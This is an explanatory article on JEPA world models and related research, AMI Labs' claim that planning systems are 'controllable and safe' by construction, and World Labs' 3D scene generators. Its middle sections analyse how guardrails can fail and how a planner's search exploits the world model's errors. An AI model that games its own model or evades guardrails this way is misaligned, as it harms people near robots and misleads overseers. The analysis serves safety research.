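The averaging problem does not affect diffusion models, the usual technology behind video generators. To train one, a program adds random noise to real examples and teaches a network to remove it. To generate something new, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. In the ball example, its first guess would be close to 0. The leftover noise then tips the ball slightly to one side, the next guess shifts the same way, and after enough steps the ball settles near −1 or +1. Over many runs, about half the balls land on each side. LeCun himself explains in the conversation with Manyika how such a network leads a noisy example back towards real data. So the ball that lands at 0 is a good argument against models that output a single best guess, including V-JEPA 2, but not against diffusion. Diffusion does need more computing, because each outcome takes many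 steps and seeing the range of outcomes means generating many of them.

Many video generators already work in a compressed space. NVIDIA's Cosmos includes diffusion models that generate a compressed version of a video and only convert it into pixels at the end. Even Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 racing agent predicted lists of 32 numbers. These systems differ from JEPA in how the encoder learns. Their encoders must keep enough information for a decoder to restore the picture, including roughly where the leaves are, which a JEPA's encoder can leave out. The disagreement is therefore about whether restoring the picture should be part of the encoder's training, which is a narrower question than whether to predict pixels or representations.

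A harder problem is that JEPA may discard relevant detail. If someone puts a cup at +1, only the landing side matters. Maes and colleagues found a mild case of this. After training LeWorldModel, they added a decoder to turn its predicted representations into pictures. In a simulated robot-arm task, the pictures showed the overall scene correctly but did not fully preserve the angle of the arm's tip, which a robot may need to grip something. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge in their 2026 paper that relevance depends on the task. The camera's viewpoint is a distraction when matching photographs with captions, but they note that a model acting through a camera has to track it.

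Xing and colleagues would keep the prediction in representation space but add a decoder, and train on the difference between the decoded prediction and what happened next. A constant encoder would do very badly on that test, so they need no special remedy for collapse. They also argue that a small error between representations does not guarantee a small error about the world. LeJEPA, which came out later the same year, answers the point about collapse well, since it prevents collapse without a decoder. It does not answer the other point, because a representation can follow a perfect bell curve and still contain no information about where the ball landed.

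### Where the evidence comes from

In July 2026 Pascale Fung, one of AMI's founders, gave a talk at ICML, a machine-learning conference. According to 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*, Fung favours JEPA over generative world models because it is smaller, faster and more resistant to noise. The article also credits V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel to the team around Fung and LeCun. LeCun co-authored both papers, but neither lists AMI Labs.

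| Work | Date | Institutions listed | AMI founders among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | June 2025 | Meta, Mila, Polytechnique Montréal | LeCun, Rabbat |
| LeJEPA | November 2025 | Brown, New York University, Meta | LeCun |
| LeWorldModel | March 2026 | Mila, Université de Montréal, New York University, Samsung, Brown | LeCun |
| *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* | May 2026 | Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, New York University | LeCun |
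| Text study | October 2026 | Brown, New York University, AMI Labs | LeCun |

### Learning from video and images

Assran and colleagues took V-JEPA 2's training samples from public collections. Most were YouTube videos, and a million were still photographs, which they repeated to make motionless clips. They started from an earlier recipe and measured how much each change added to the average accuracy on six classification tasks. Using 22 million samples instead of 2 million added 1.0 percentage point, enlarging the encoder from 300 million to a billion parameters added 1.5, and training for longer added 0.8. Together with longer clips and higher-resolution images, these changes raised the average from 84.2% to 88.2%.

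For these tests, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a small classifier on its representations. The results fit what LeCun would expect from a model that learns by predicting video. On Something-Something v2, where the right label depends on how objects move, V-JEPA 2 scored 75.3%, compared with 69.7% for InternVideo2, the best of the other video encoders tested, and 50.7% for DINOv2, a Meta model trained on still images. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs, V-JEPA 2 scored 84.6%, below both DINOv2 (86.1%) and Google's SigLIP2 (88.0%).

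It is harder to say how much of this is due to JEPA. The rival encoders learned from different data, and Assran and colleagues say they can only compare whole systems. VideoMAEv2 is a useful comparison because it also learns by filling in masked video, but it predicts pixels. With a similar number of parameters, it scored 56.1% on Something-Something v2 and 71.4% on ImageNet. JEPA's lead is large, but VideoMAEv2 had different training data and perhaps a different probe.

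Another test required the system to predict actions in Epic-Kitchens-100, a collection of 100 hours of cooking filmed from the cook's point of view. The system watches a clip that stops one second before the next action and makes five guesses from more than 3,500 possible actions. V-JEPA 2 with a probe included the right action in its guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over the kinds of action. The figure for the previous best system, built on an LLM with eight billion parameters, was 27.6%.

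LeJEPA stands out more for its reliability than for record accuracy. Balestriero and LeCun trained about 50 network designs on a small set of images with the same loss, and all of them learned useful representations, with accuracies between 91.5% and 95%. LeJEPA models trained on only 11,000 pictures of galaxies classified galaxies better than DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, which had learned from vast numbers of everyday photographs. LeJEPA performed about as well as I-JEPA, an earlier JEPA for images. A LeJEPA model averaged 79.5% over eight datasets and I-JEPA averaged 78.5%, although the LeJEPA model had half as many parameters and made a third as many passes through the training images. An improved version of I-JEPA averaged 80.7%.

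A year later, Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, reported that SIGReg does not produce the bell curve it aims for. They also think the aim is wrong. In an evenly spread bell curve, a representation's length is independent of its direction, but LeJEPA's prediction term ties the two together, so the two halves of the loss conflict. Their looser penalty matched LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. This undermines the claim that LeJEPA had found the ideal target, but it does not undermine JEPA itself, since the more efficient method is also a JEPA.

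### A small world model

LeWorldModel comes closer to what AMI Labs says it wants to build, because its predictions depend on actions. Maes and colleagues trained it on recordings of simulated tasks, each made up of images and the actions taken between them. The encoder compresses each image into 192 numbers, and the predictor uses recent representations and the actions to predict the next representation. The loss is the squared prediction error plus SIGReg. The model has 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics chip in a few hours.

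The LeWorldModel paper compares its model with two other JEPA models, PLDM and DINO-WM, on four tasks. PLDM also learns everything from the recordings, but needs a loss with seven terms. DINO-WM uses a frozen DINOv2 encoder, already trained on about 142 million images. LeWorldModel beat both at moving a two-jointed arm to a target and at pushing a block into position, where its success rate was 18% higher than PLDM's. DINO-WM was slightly better at moving a cube in a 3D scene. LeWorldModel planned in less than a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, largely because it encodes an image with about 200 times fewer tokens.

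It did worst on the easiest task, in which a dot moves between two rooms, and lost to both rivals there. Maes and colleagues suspect the SIGReg penalty is the cause. The position of a dot takes only two numbers to describe, but the penalty requires a bell curve in all 192 dimensions, so the encoder has to fill the rest with something. Other limitations they list are short planning horizons and the need for recordings that cover the environment well. All four tasks were simulations, so the results are little evidence yet of how the model would perform in real kitchens or factories.

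### When the method provably works

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, ask under what conditions the representation contains the true state of the world. They imagine a world with a few hidden variables, such as positions and speeds, which a camera turns into images in some complicated way. In the simplest version each variable changes according to

$$z' = r z + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\eta$$

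where $z$ is its present value, $z'$ the next one, $r$ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the present carries over, and $\eta$ fresh random noise. They prove that in such a world LeJEPA recovers the hidden variables up to a rotation. The representation has the right distances between states, but each of its numbers may mix several variables, such as a position and a speed.

Klindt and colleagues also prove that, within the class of worlds they study, the guarantee holds only if the hidden variables follow a bell curve. The ball and peg example does not meet this condition, because a variable that is always −1 or +1 does not follow a bell curve. Many facts that matter in daily life don't meet it either, such as whether a door is locked or a glass is broken. However, they show that the guarantee weakens gradually when the conditions hold only approximately, and they report supporting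 experiments, including robot control from images.

The rotation doesn't affect a planner that only measures the distance to a goal, because distances stay the same whichever way the space is turned. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) calls relying on distance alone a strong assumption, however. It fails if, say, one variable is harder to change than another. *DSReg* (2026) proposes a different penalty intended to recover each variable separately.

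### The October 2026 text study

AMI's name appears on a study of text, although the company says intelligence does not start in language. Balestriero and LeCun put the study online on 29 October. Its headline result was that a JEPA with 109 million parameters had beaten LLMs up to 660 times larger. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, reports that an AI influencer said a few days later that LeCun had been right.

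The comparison measured how closely a text model agrees with a vision model. Balestriero and LeCun took 1,024 captioned pictures and gave the pictures to DINOv2, which was trained without text, and the captions to a text model. For each picture, they found the ten others that DINOv2 rated most similar, and for its caption, the ten others that the text model rated most similar. They then counted how many of the ten matched. If both models organise the world in the same way, a photograph of a lighthouse and its caption should have the same neighbours. Chance gives about 0.1 matches out of ten.

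| Text model | Parameters | Average matches out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA, trained to match different descriptions of the same picture | 109 million | 1.84 |
| Next-word prediction on the same texts | 109 million | 1.11 |
| JEPA, trained to match two masked copies of the same text | 109 million | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 1.54 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 1.51 |

The winning JEPA learned from texts attached to 940 million web images. Each image came with three texts, and the JEPA was trained to give similar representations to texts about the same image. It was trained on a total of 116 billion tokens, while the two large LLMs, both from 2024, were trained on 15 to 18 trillion.

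The JEPA in the third row of the table learned from masked copies of a single text, the nearest equivalent to V-JEPA 2's masked video, and did worse than ordinary next-word prediction. Predicting representations was therefore not enough to outperform next-word prediction. The advantage came from pairing texts that described the same picture. The training method mattered too, because in a smaller experiment next-word prediction gained almost nothing from training on pairs of captions.

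The study's reliance on knowing which texts belong together is also its main weakness, as Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge. An AI captioner that could see the images wrote two of the three texts, so the JEPA received some visual information through them. When the researchers replaced those descriptions with a paraphrase by a program that had not seen the image, the score in a smaller run fell from 1.07 to 0.60. The main result also varied between training runs. A fourth run, with a stronger SIGReg penalty, scored 1.21, which lowers the average of all four to 1.68, still ahead of every LLM they tested.

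The test does not measure whether a model can answer a question, follow an argument or predict what happens next, which is most of what people use LLMs for. It also has little relevance to AMI's own plans. The JEPA in the study compares two representations directly, and Balestriero and LeCun note that their theory does not cover JEPAs used as world models, which need a trained predictor and often take an action as input.

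## Planning with a world model, and AMI's claim of control

To use a world model's predictions, a robot needs a procedure that turns them into a choice of action. AMI Labs intends to use planning for this, and also presents planning as a safety feature. On its website, it promises systems that are "controllable and safe" and that plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails".

### The planning loop

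Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf. With a JEPA, the program usually works like this:

1. It encodes the current camera image, along with a picture of the goal, in which the cup is on the shelf.
2. It proposes a large number of action sequences.
3. It rolls each sequence out in the world model, which gives a predicted final representation.
4. It scores each sequence with a cost, usually the distance between the predicted final representation and that of the goal.
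5. It carries out the first action of the sequence with the lowest cost.
6. It takes a new image and starts again.

Engineers call this loop model predictive control. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes LeCun's 2022 architecture as working this way, with a separate cost module for the scoring. In V-JEPA 2-AC, the version of V-JEPA 2 that takes actions as input, the cost is

$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \left\lVert\, P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \,\right\rVert_1$$

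where $a_{1:T}$ is a candidate sequence of $T$ actions, $s_k$ the present position of the gripper, $z_k$ the representation of the present image and $z_g$ that of the goal. $P$ is the representation that the model predicts after the last action.

No computer could try every sequence of actions, so V-JEPA 2-AC uses a search procedure called the cross-entropy method. It draws its first candidates at random from a bell curve and keeps the few that score best. It then shifts and narrows the curve to fit those few, and draws again. After several rounds, it takes the centre of the curve as its plan.

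Maes and colleagues point out that a longer rollout lets the planner look further ahead but accumulates more error and takes more computing. Planning again from a new image limits the error, because it replaces a prediction with an observation.

A guardrail can enter the loop in two ways. As a constraint, it makes the program throw out any sequence whose predicted states break a rule, such as staying half a metre away from people. As an added cost, it makes such sequences look worse:

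$$C = C_{\text{goal}} + \lambda \sum_{t} \max\big(0,\, -g(\hat{s}_t)\big)$$

Here $g$ is negative whenever the predicted state $\hat{s}_t$ breaks the rule, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With an added cost, the program may still break the rule if doing so brings it close enough to the goal. A constraint excludes every plan that is predicted to break the rule, which sometimes leaves the program with no acceptable plan.

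### Robots in two laboratories

To build V-JEPA 2-AC, Assran and colleagues froze the V-JEPA 2 encoder and trained a new predictor on just under 62 hours of video from Droid, a public collection of recordings in which people steer a Franka robot arm by remote control. The recordings include failures and successes, and the researchers used no labels to tell them apart. Each action is seven numbers that describe how the gripper moves, turns and opens or closes. The team then ran the model on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid, with a single camera and no further training.

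They compared it with two other systems. The first, Octo, is a policy that maps images directly to actions. It had learned from over a million robot recordings, and the team trained it further on all of Droid. The second was a planner that used NVIDIA's video generator, Cosmos, as its world model, and the team ran this comparison only in the second laboratory.

| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
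|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% | 60% | – |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% | 70% | – |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 50% | 0% |

V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds to choose each action and Cosmos needed four minutes, even though V-JEPA 2-AC considered ten times as many candidates. At that speed, Cosmos takes over an hour to pick up and place one object. This is good evidence for LeCun's argument about efficiency, since both planners ran on the same graphics chip with the same search method. The comparison is weaker evidence about the quality of their predictions. Cosmos had only 80 candidates per round, and Assran and colleagues adapted it themselves, in what they believe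 was the first reported attempt to control a robot with it. Each single-laboratory percentage also comes from ten trials. V-JEPA 2-AC did better at picking up and placing a cup than at just grasping one, which is odd because the longer task includes a grasp.

The planning in these experiments was also limited. In the comparison with Cosmos, both systems planned only one action ahead, and no action could move the gripper more than about 13 cm. For the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied the longer plan as three pictures showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The program switched to the next picture after a fixed number of steps. The team also had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked, because the model has to infer the direction of the robot's axes from the image alone.

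In one test, the movement with the best score was about half as long as the correct one. An arm that looks again after every action can correct such an error with another movement.

### Longer plans

Later studies have looked for better ways to plan with JEPA models. Terver, Yang and colleagues, including LeCun, varied one part of the system at a time in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (2025). Their best combination outperformed V-JEPA 2-AC, but for handling real objects it used DINOv3, an encoder trained on still images, instead of V-JEPA 2's encoder. This slightly weakens the case that predicting video is the best way to learn representations for acting, although the part that predicts the effects of actions was still a JEPA. The team also cautions that the search has no theoretical guarantee of producing a feasible plan.

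In October 2026 LeCun, Rabbat and three others published a planning study with AMI's name on it, *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026). *H-JEPA* stacks several JEPAs. Each level predicts in its own representation space, in steps twice as long as those of the level below. The top level plans a rough route to the goal, and the first predicted state on that route becomes the target for the level below. This repeats down to the level that controls the motors.

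Their clearest result comes from a simulation in which a four-legged robot walks through a maze. A three-level planner succeeded in 73% of attempts, compared with 18% for a single-level planner, and used less computing. The robot's legs swing back and forth many times while its position in the maze changes slowly. The higher levels retained information about the position but not about the legs, which are hard to predict far ahead. Distance to the goal at those levels therefore depended on where the robot was in the maze, regardless of how its legs were positioned. When the researchers used this better measure of distance without also splitting the route into stages, success never exceeded 31%.

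A fourth level lowered the figure to 63%, and three levels did badly at pushing a block, probably because the recordings of that task were too short. For real robots, the team tested only how well the plans matched existing Droid recordings, without having a robot carry them out.

How a planner scores its plans can matter as much as the model. A planner may look ten steps ahead, carry out three and then plan again, so it never carries out the tenth step as planned. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang found that models like LeWorldModel did much better on two standard tasks when the planner scored each plan at the last step it would carry out. One was the two-room task, on which LeWorldModel had done worst. Maes and colleagues suspected the SIGReg penalty, but the scoring was probably part of the problem too.

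### Controllable by construction

LeCun's safety claim is older than AMI Labs. In an interview with Newsweek in April 2025, which VentureBeat quoted when AMI raised its first money, he said that people can set the objectives of such systems and that, "by construction", the systems can do nothing except accomplish them. In a talk in Paris, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, he called for systems that are safe by design, and contrasted them with LLMs, which developers make safe by fine-tuning. The full argument needs four premises:

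- The system acts only by carrying out the plan with the lowest cost that its guardrails allow.
- People decide what the cost and the guardrails are.
- A plan that obeys the guardrails in the model also obeys them in reality.
- The cost and the guardrails cover everything that matters.

The first two are about how the system is built, and they do give it an advantage. An LLM learns to refuse harmful requests from examples, so an unusual wording may get past its training. A constraint applies to every candidate plan, and the wording of a request can't remove it. But this advantage comes from planning, not from JEPA, so a planner that uses Cosmos has it too.

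The other two premises are about the world, and no system design can guarantee them. At most, the system is guaranteed "by construction" to pursue its goals as the model represents them.

### The cart and the wall

Suppose a cart at position 0 has to get as close as possible to position 3. It has two moves, each of 1 or 2 units, and may also stop early. A guardrail requires it to stop before a wall at 3.5. The world model predicts that the cart will move as far as commanded, but every move is actually 25% longer.

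| Plan | Predicted end | Does the guardrail allow it? | Real end, if the wall were not there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 1 | 2 | Yes | 2.5 |
| 1, then 2 | 3 | Yes | 3.75 |
| 2, then 1 | 3 | Yes | 3.75 |
| 2, then 2 | 4 | No | 5 |

The program picks "1, then 2", and the cart hits the wall even though the search worked, the goal was reasonable and the plan satisfied the guardrail.

Checking the cart's position again after the first move does not keep it from hitting the wall. The cart is now at 1.25, and the model predicts that a move of 2 will end at 3.25, short of the wall, but the move actually ends at 3.75. If the cart had made the longer move first, it would have stood at 2.5. The model would then have predicted that a move of 1 ends exactly at the wall, so the guardrail would have stopped the cart in time. But before the first move, the model predicts the same end position for both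 orders, so choosing the safer one is a matter of luck.

The program could instead learn from the first move, which went 1.25 units when the model predicted 1. LeCun's nearest published answer to the problem of model error is similar. While discussing curiosity and how infants learn with Manyika, he said that future systems should be able to predict how reliable their own predictions are. When the result of an action is uncertain, he said, they should take the action, observe what happens and correct the model if it was wrong. This is good advice when a mistake would do little harm, as when a baby drops a toy, but uncertainty is a reason not to move a cart that might hit a wall.

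Another remedy is a safety margin. If engineers know that moves can run 25% long, they can require even the longest possible move to end before the wall. The cart would then choose "1, then 1" and stop at 2.5, which is as close to 3 as it can safely get. But if the moves came out exactly as commanded, the margin would make the cart stop at 2 when it could have reached 3.

In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) built a margin of this kind for simulated parking, using LeWorldModel as the predictor. They added one network that converts its predicted representations into positions and angles, and another that marks the obstacles in the current image. They then measured the prediction errors on drives kept out of training, and drew a band around each predicted path wide enough to contain the real path with a chosen probability. The planner accepts a path only if the whole band is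 clear and the vehicle could still stop safely. On the hardest task, parking a tractor with a trailer, this cut unsafe runs from 34.4% to zero and raised the success rate from 60.4% to 82.3%.

This is the best evidence that guardrails can work with a JEPA, but they need a lot that the JEPA does not provide. Kim and colleagues had to train the additional networks on labelled positions and obstacles, while LeWorldModel learns without such labels. Their guarantee is probabilistic. It assumes that the obstacles stay still, and it holds only if the plans in use resemble the ones on which they measured the errors.

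### When the search finds the model's mistakes

That last assumption is hard to meet, because a planner does not choose its plans at random. A plan can have a low predicted cost because it is good, or because the model is wrong about it. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, write this as

$$C_{\text{pred}}(a) = C_{\text{true}}(a) - \epsilon(a)$$

where $\epsilon(a)$ is the model's optimism about plan $a$. A program that searches for the lowest predicted cost is also searching for large values of $\epsilon$.

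They measured the effect in the same simulated maze, using a three-level H-JEPA. At 720 points along the robot's path, they let the planner improve its actions for up to 90 rounds, then carried out the plans in the simulator. Over the first ten rounds, the real distance from the target, measured in representation space, fell from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 rounds it had risen to 23.4, while the predicted distance was still falling. The gap between the predicted and real distances had grown from 8.6 to 16.7, so most of the extra computing had gone into exploiting the model's errors.

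Liu and colleagues also tested how often the model could identify the best of eight plans. It picked the best one 27% of the time when the plans were movements from its training recordings, but only 12% of the time, about the same as guessing, when the plans were heavily optimised. They therefore trained another network on recorded movements to propose sensible plans, and used the world model mainly to choose among them. This worked better, took less computing, and reduced the share of intermediate targets inside a wall from 2.31% to 0.31%.

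*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the model only ranks a limited number of proposals and separate outputs estimate the risk of each. But a planner kept close to familiar behaviour loses some of its ability to handle new situations, which was the main attraction of planning.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested guardrails in which a world model predicts whether an LLM agent's action will lead to danger and which rules it will break. Giving the predictions more influence made agents safer in some environments and with some models, but not consistently, and it could also stop agents from finishing their tasks.

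### What the guardrails leave out

Even a perfect world model would not make up for a poorly chosen cost function. If the cost function doesn't penalize spilling, a robot that has to move a full cup to a shelf without hitting anything can obey its guardrail and still pour coffee over the floor. It would still have accomplished the goals it had, which is what LeCun promises.

The usual objective, minimizing the distance from a goal picture, has a similar weakness. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) warns that this distance may not reflect how close an outcome is to success. If the picture shows the shelf in morning light, for example, the change in light may account for part of the distance measured in the evening.

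The guardrail in the cart example was easy to write because the position was a single number. LeWorldModel describes a scene with 192 numbers, none of which has an assigned meaning. Even under the conditions in which Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero proved that the method recovers the true state, each number may mix several quantities. A rule like "stay half a metre away from people" therefore needs another network to extract that distance from the representation, and that network will also make errors.

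The planner also can't use information that the encoder has left out. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes "physical representation laziness", in which the representation has not collapsed but still lacks physical facts that the planner needs. The proposed fix is to train the encoder partly on labelled physical quantities.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that two situations can be the same for a task but differ in a way that affects safety. For example, a cup of cold water and a cup of boiling water are equally easy to put on a shelf. The paper also lists hazards that are hard to audit as a weakness of models that predict representations. Video generators have an advantage here because a person can watch the predicted future, but the paper warns that a realistic picture can hide bad physics.

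A guardrail must also act early enough, because a fast cart may be unable to stop in time even when it is well short of the wall. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) therefore counts a state as safe only if the agent can still avoid failure from it. But the agent has to judge this from its own representation, so the method fails if the representation leaves out the wall. AMI's website does not explain how the company will write its guardrails or check that they work.

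### Whether LLMs can plan

Along with his claim about control, LeCun criticizes his competitors. In January 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that LLMs cannot truly reason or plan because they lack a world model, and that an agent without one will inevitably make mistakes.

One of his reasons is that a pure LLM does not search. It produces one word after another and never compares whole answers. He told Manyika that some newer systems generate many answers and pick the best, but he called this a "very primitive" form of search.

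An older reason concerns errors that build up. In the slides for his Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) supposed that each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

$$(1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% per token, the chance that a 500-token answer is correct is less than 1%. The slides conclude that LLMs "are not controllable". However, the formula assumes that errors are independent and can't be repaired. The second assumption fails for an agent that runs its program, reads the error message and fixes the bug. Rollouts in a world model also accumulate errors, and planners correct for them in a similar way, by observing the world again.

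*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, a 2024 paper by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, provided some of the best-known evidence for LeCun's side. They trained language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. As 蒋 recounts, the models gave plausible routes but did badly when they had to detour. Good answers on ordinary journeys therefore did not prove that the models had learned a coherent map.

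The study is weaker evidence about the agents of 2026. Its models had learned from directions, whereas a current agent can look up a street map and write a short program to find the detour. H-JEPA's predictions also became unreliable when the search moved away from familiar actions, so the weakness isn't limited to language models.

The strongest evidence against LeCun's January claim came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean community certified it the next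 day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Such work involves planning in the ordinary sense of the word, because the agent has to set intermediate goals, give up on approaches that fail and keep track of what remains to be done.

LeCun claimed that LLMs lack a world model and therefore cannot plan. If these systems plan without a world model, then planning does not require one. If they have learned a good enough model of mathematics and code, he is wrong that they lack one in those fields. He could reply that they are no longer pure LLMs, and he said in the January interview that the latest chatbots combine an LLM with many other components. That fairly describes Claude working with a proof checker. But it makes the claim about pure LLMs much less important, because few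 people now use one on its own.

LeCun has a better defence in the narrower claim that LLMs are limited in handling continuous, noisy data, such as the output of cameras and other sensors. According to Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, he accepts that LLMs work for coding and mathematics, because reasoning there largely consists of manipulating symbols. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he said again in Paris in July 2026 that LLMs handle symbols well but do not understand the physical world. His evidence was that there are still no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves anywhere.

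The Riemann proof does not refute that. A proof involves no sensor noise, and Lean can reject a bad step before it causes harm, while a robot may detect a bad grip only when the cup breaks. But the lack of domestic robots doesn't show that a world model is the missing part, let alone a JEPA. V-JEPA 2-AC grasped a box in only a quarter of its attempts.

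## Generating 3D scenes: World Labs

World Labs' models generate rooms, streets and castles that a person can look at from many sides. V-JEPA 2-AC can't do this, though it can estimate where a movement of the gripper will lead. By January 2026 World Labs had shown two such systems, Marble and RTFM. Marble stores a place as a 3D scene, while RTFM generates each picture as the viewer moves, without a stored scene.

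### Marble

World Labs opened Marble to everyone on 12 November 2025. According to the launch post, *Marble* (2025), the product accepts a short text, one picture, several pictures of different sides of a place, a short video, or a rough 3D layout. Given a single picture of a kitchen, Marble has to fill in whatever is behind the camera, but it has less to fill in when given more pictures.

In an editing mode called Chisel, the user builds the room from plain boxes and planes, then describes the style in words, and Marble fills in the detail without moving the walls. Users can also remove an object from a finished scene, change all the counters to black granite, or join several scenes into a larger one. If a region looks poor, they can have Marble regenerate it in more detail. World Labs mentions the back of a table and the far corner of a room as typical weak spots.

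Marble can export a scene as Gaussian splats, triangle meshes or video. Gaussian splats look best. Triangle meshes, which describe surfaces as many small flat triangles, work with most game engines and design software. Marble also makes a coarse "collider" mesh that a physics engine can use to detect collisions. The video follows a camera path that the user chooses. According to *Generated, Editable Virtual Spaces*, in the newsletter The Batch, Marble stood out because users could save and edit its spaces, which earlier models that generated spaces on the fly typically didn't allow.

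### What a splat scene contains

Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues (2023), in *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering*, showed how to reconstruct a real place from photographs as a collection of blobs. Marble uses the same kind of representation for places that may never have existed. The scenes in the 2023 tests took one to five million blobs each. For every blob, the file stores:

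- its position;
- its size, shape and tilt, so that a blob can be a ball, a needle or a flat disc;
- its opacity, which is greatest at the centre and fades outwards along a bell curve, or Gaussian;
- its colour, which can vary with the direction of view, so that a polished table shines from one side only.

To draw a view, a program flattens the blobs onto the picture as seen from the camera, sorts them from near to far and blends them. The colour of one pixel is

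$$C = \sum_{i} c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i} (1-\alpha_j)$$

where $c_i$ is the colour of blob $i$ and $\alpha_i$ its opacity at that pixel. The product is the share of light that gets past all the nearer blobs. Suppose a red chair stands in front of a white wall, and a pixel lies on the blurry edge of the chair's back. A red blob with opacity 0.6 comes first and a white one with opacity 0.9 comes second. Red contributes 0.6 of the colour and white contributes $0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$, so the pixel is pink. The remaining 0.04 comes from whatever is behind the wall's first layer of blobs.

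When the viewer turns towards the window, the program flattens and sorts the blobs again for the new direction but doesn't change the stored list. When the viewer turns back, the same list and camera position give the same picture, so the chair will still be there, and still red, after an hour. This guarantees only that the scene is consistent. If Marble inferred the wrong position for the chair's fourth leg, the leg will be in that wrong position every time.

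The format has no entry for time. Kerbl and colleagues take photographs of a static scene as input, and each blob has one position.

### RTFM

A month before Marble opened, World Labs' *RTFM* (2025) presented a model that doesn't use the blobs. RTFM, short for "real-time frame model", takes one or more pictures of a place and generates the view from wherever the user moves next. It runs fast enough on a single NVIDIA H100 chip for the user to steer. The model learned to produce shadows and reflections from large amounts of video, whereas ordinary 3D software needs people to write rules for both.

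Although World Labs specialises in 3D, it leaves the 3D out partly because suitable training data is scarce. According to its June 2026 taxonomy, examples with explicit geometry and material properties are orders of magnitude scarcer than internet video, which a model that predicts frames can learn from directly. The company also expects simple methods that improve with more computing to outperform others eventually.

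Memory is a problem if the only record of the room is the frames already shown, because that record grows as the user explores and each new frame takes more computation to make. World Labs estimated that an obvious design, running at 4K resolution and 60 frames a second, would have to produce over 100,000 tokens a second. To keep an hour of exploration consistent, it would have to take into account well over 100 million tokens.

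RTFM avoids this problem by tagging each frame with the position and direction of the camera. When the user turns back to the chair, the program fetches the frames made near that viewpoint and gives only those to the network. World Labs says the place persists however long the user stays. But the network redraws the chair each time, so whether it looks the same depends on how well the network has learned, whereas in Marble the file format ensures that it does.

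### Pushing a chair

In January 2026, nothing in a Marble or RTFM world could respond to a push. Marble could add smoke, flames and running water to an exported video, but not to the scene itself. World Labs named interaction as a next step for Marble, and worlds in which things move as a next step for RTFM.

Suppose a robot has a Marble scene of a dining room and has to slide a chair towards the table. It can use the scene to work out roughly where the chair stands, how high the seat is and whether anything blocks the way. It can also predict what its camera will see from the other side of the room.

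But the robot also needs to know whether the chair will slide or fall over. Say it pushes horizontally at height $h$, and the chair's centre of mass is a horizontal distance $w$ from the far legs. If the chair weighs $W$ and the coefficient of friction between its feet and the floor is $k$, sliding takes a force of $kW$ and tipping takes $Ww/h$. The chair does whichever takes less force, so it slides only if

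$$k < \frac{w}{h}$$

With $w$ = 20 cm and a push at seat height, 45 cm, the limit is 0.44. A chair on felt pads, with a friction of perhaps 0.3, slides, while the same chair on rubber feet, at perhaps 0.6, tips over. The chair can have identical splats in both cases because the pads are hidden under the legs. The robot can estimate $h$ and $w$ from the stored scene, but not $k$. It would also need the chair's weight to know how hard to push.

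The blobs also don't record which of them belong to the chair. An engineer could separate the chair from the floor, give its mesh to a physics engine and enter values for its weight and friction. The engine would then predict the result of the push. *Game Worlds on Tap*, also in The Batch, described an earlier World Labs system that likewise left physics and game mechanics to other software.

Even then, the geometry has to be right. World Labs warns that AI-generated geometry can look correct but have the wrong scale or contain surfaces that pass through one another, which makes the physics nonsensical. A single photograph isn't enough to tell a dining room from a doll's house, and a robot that misjudges the scale will reach for a chair in the wrong place.

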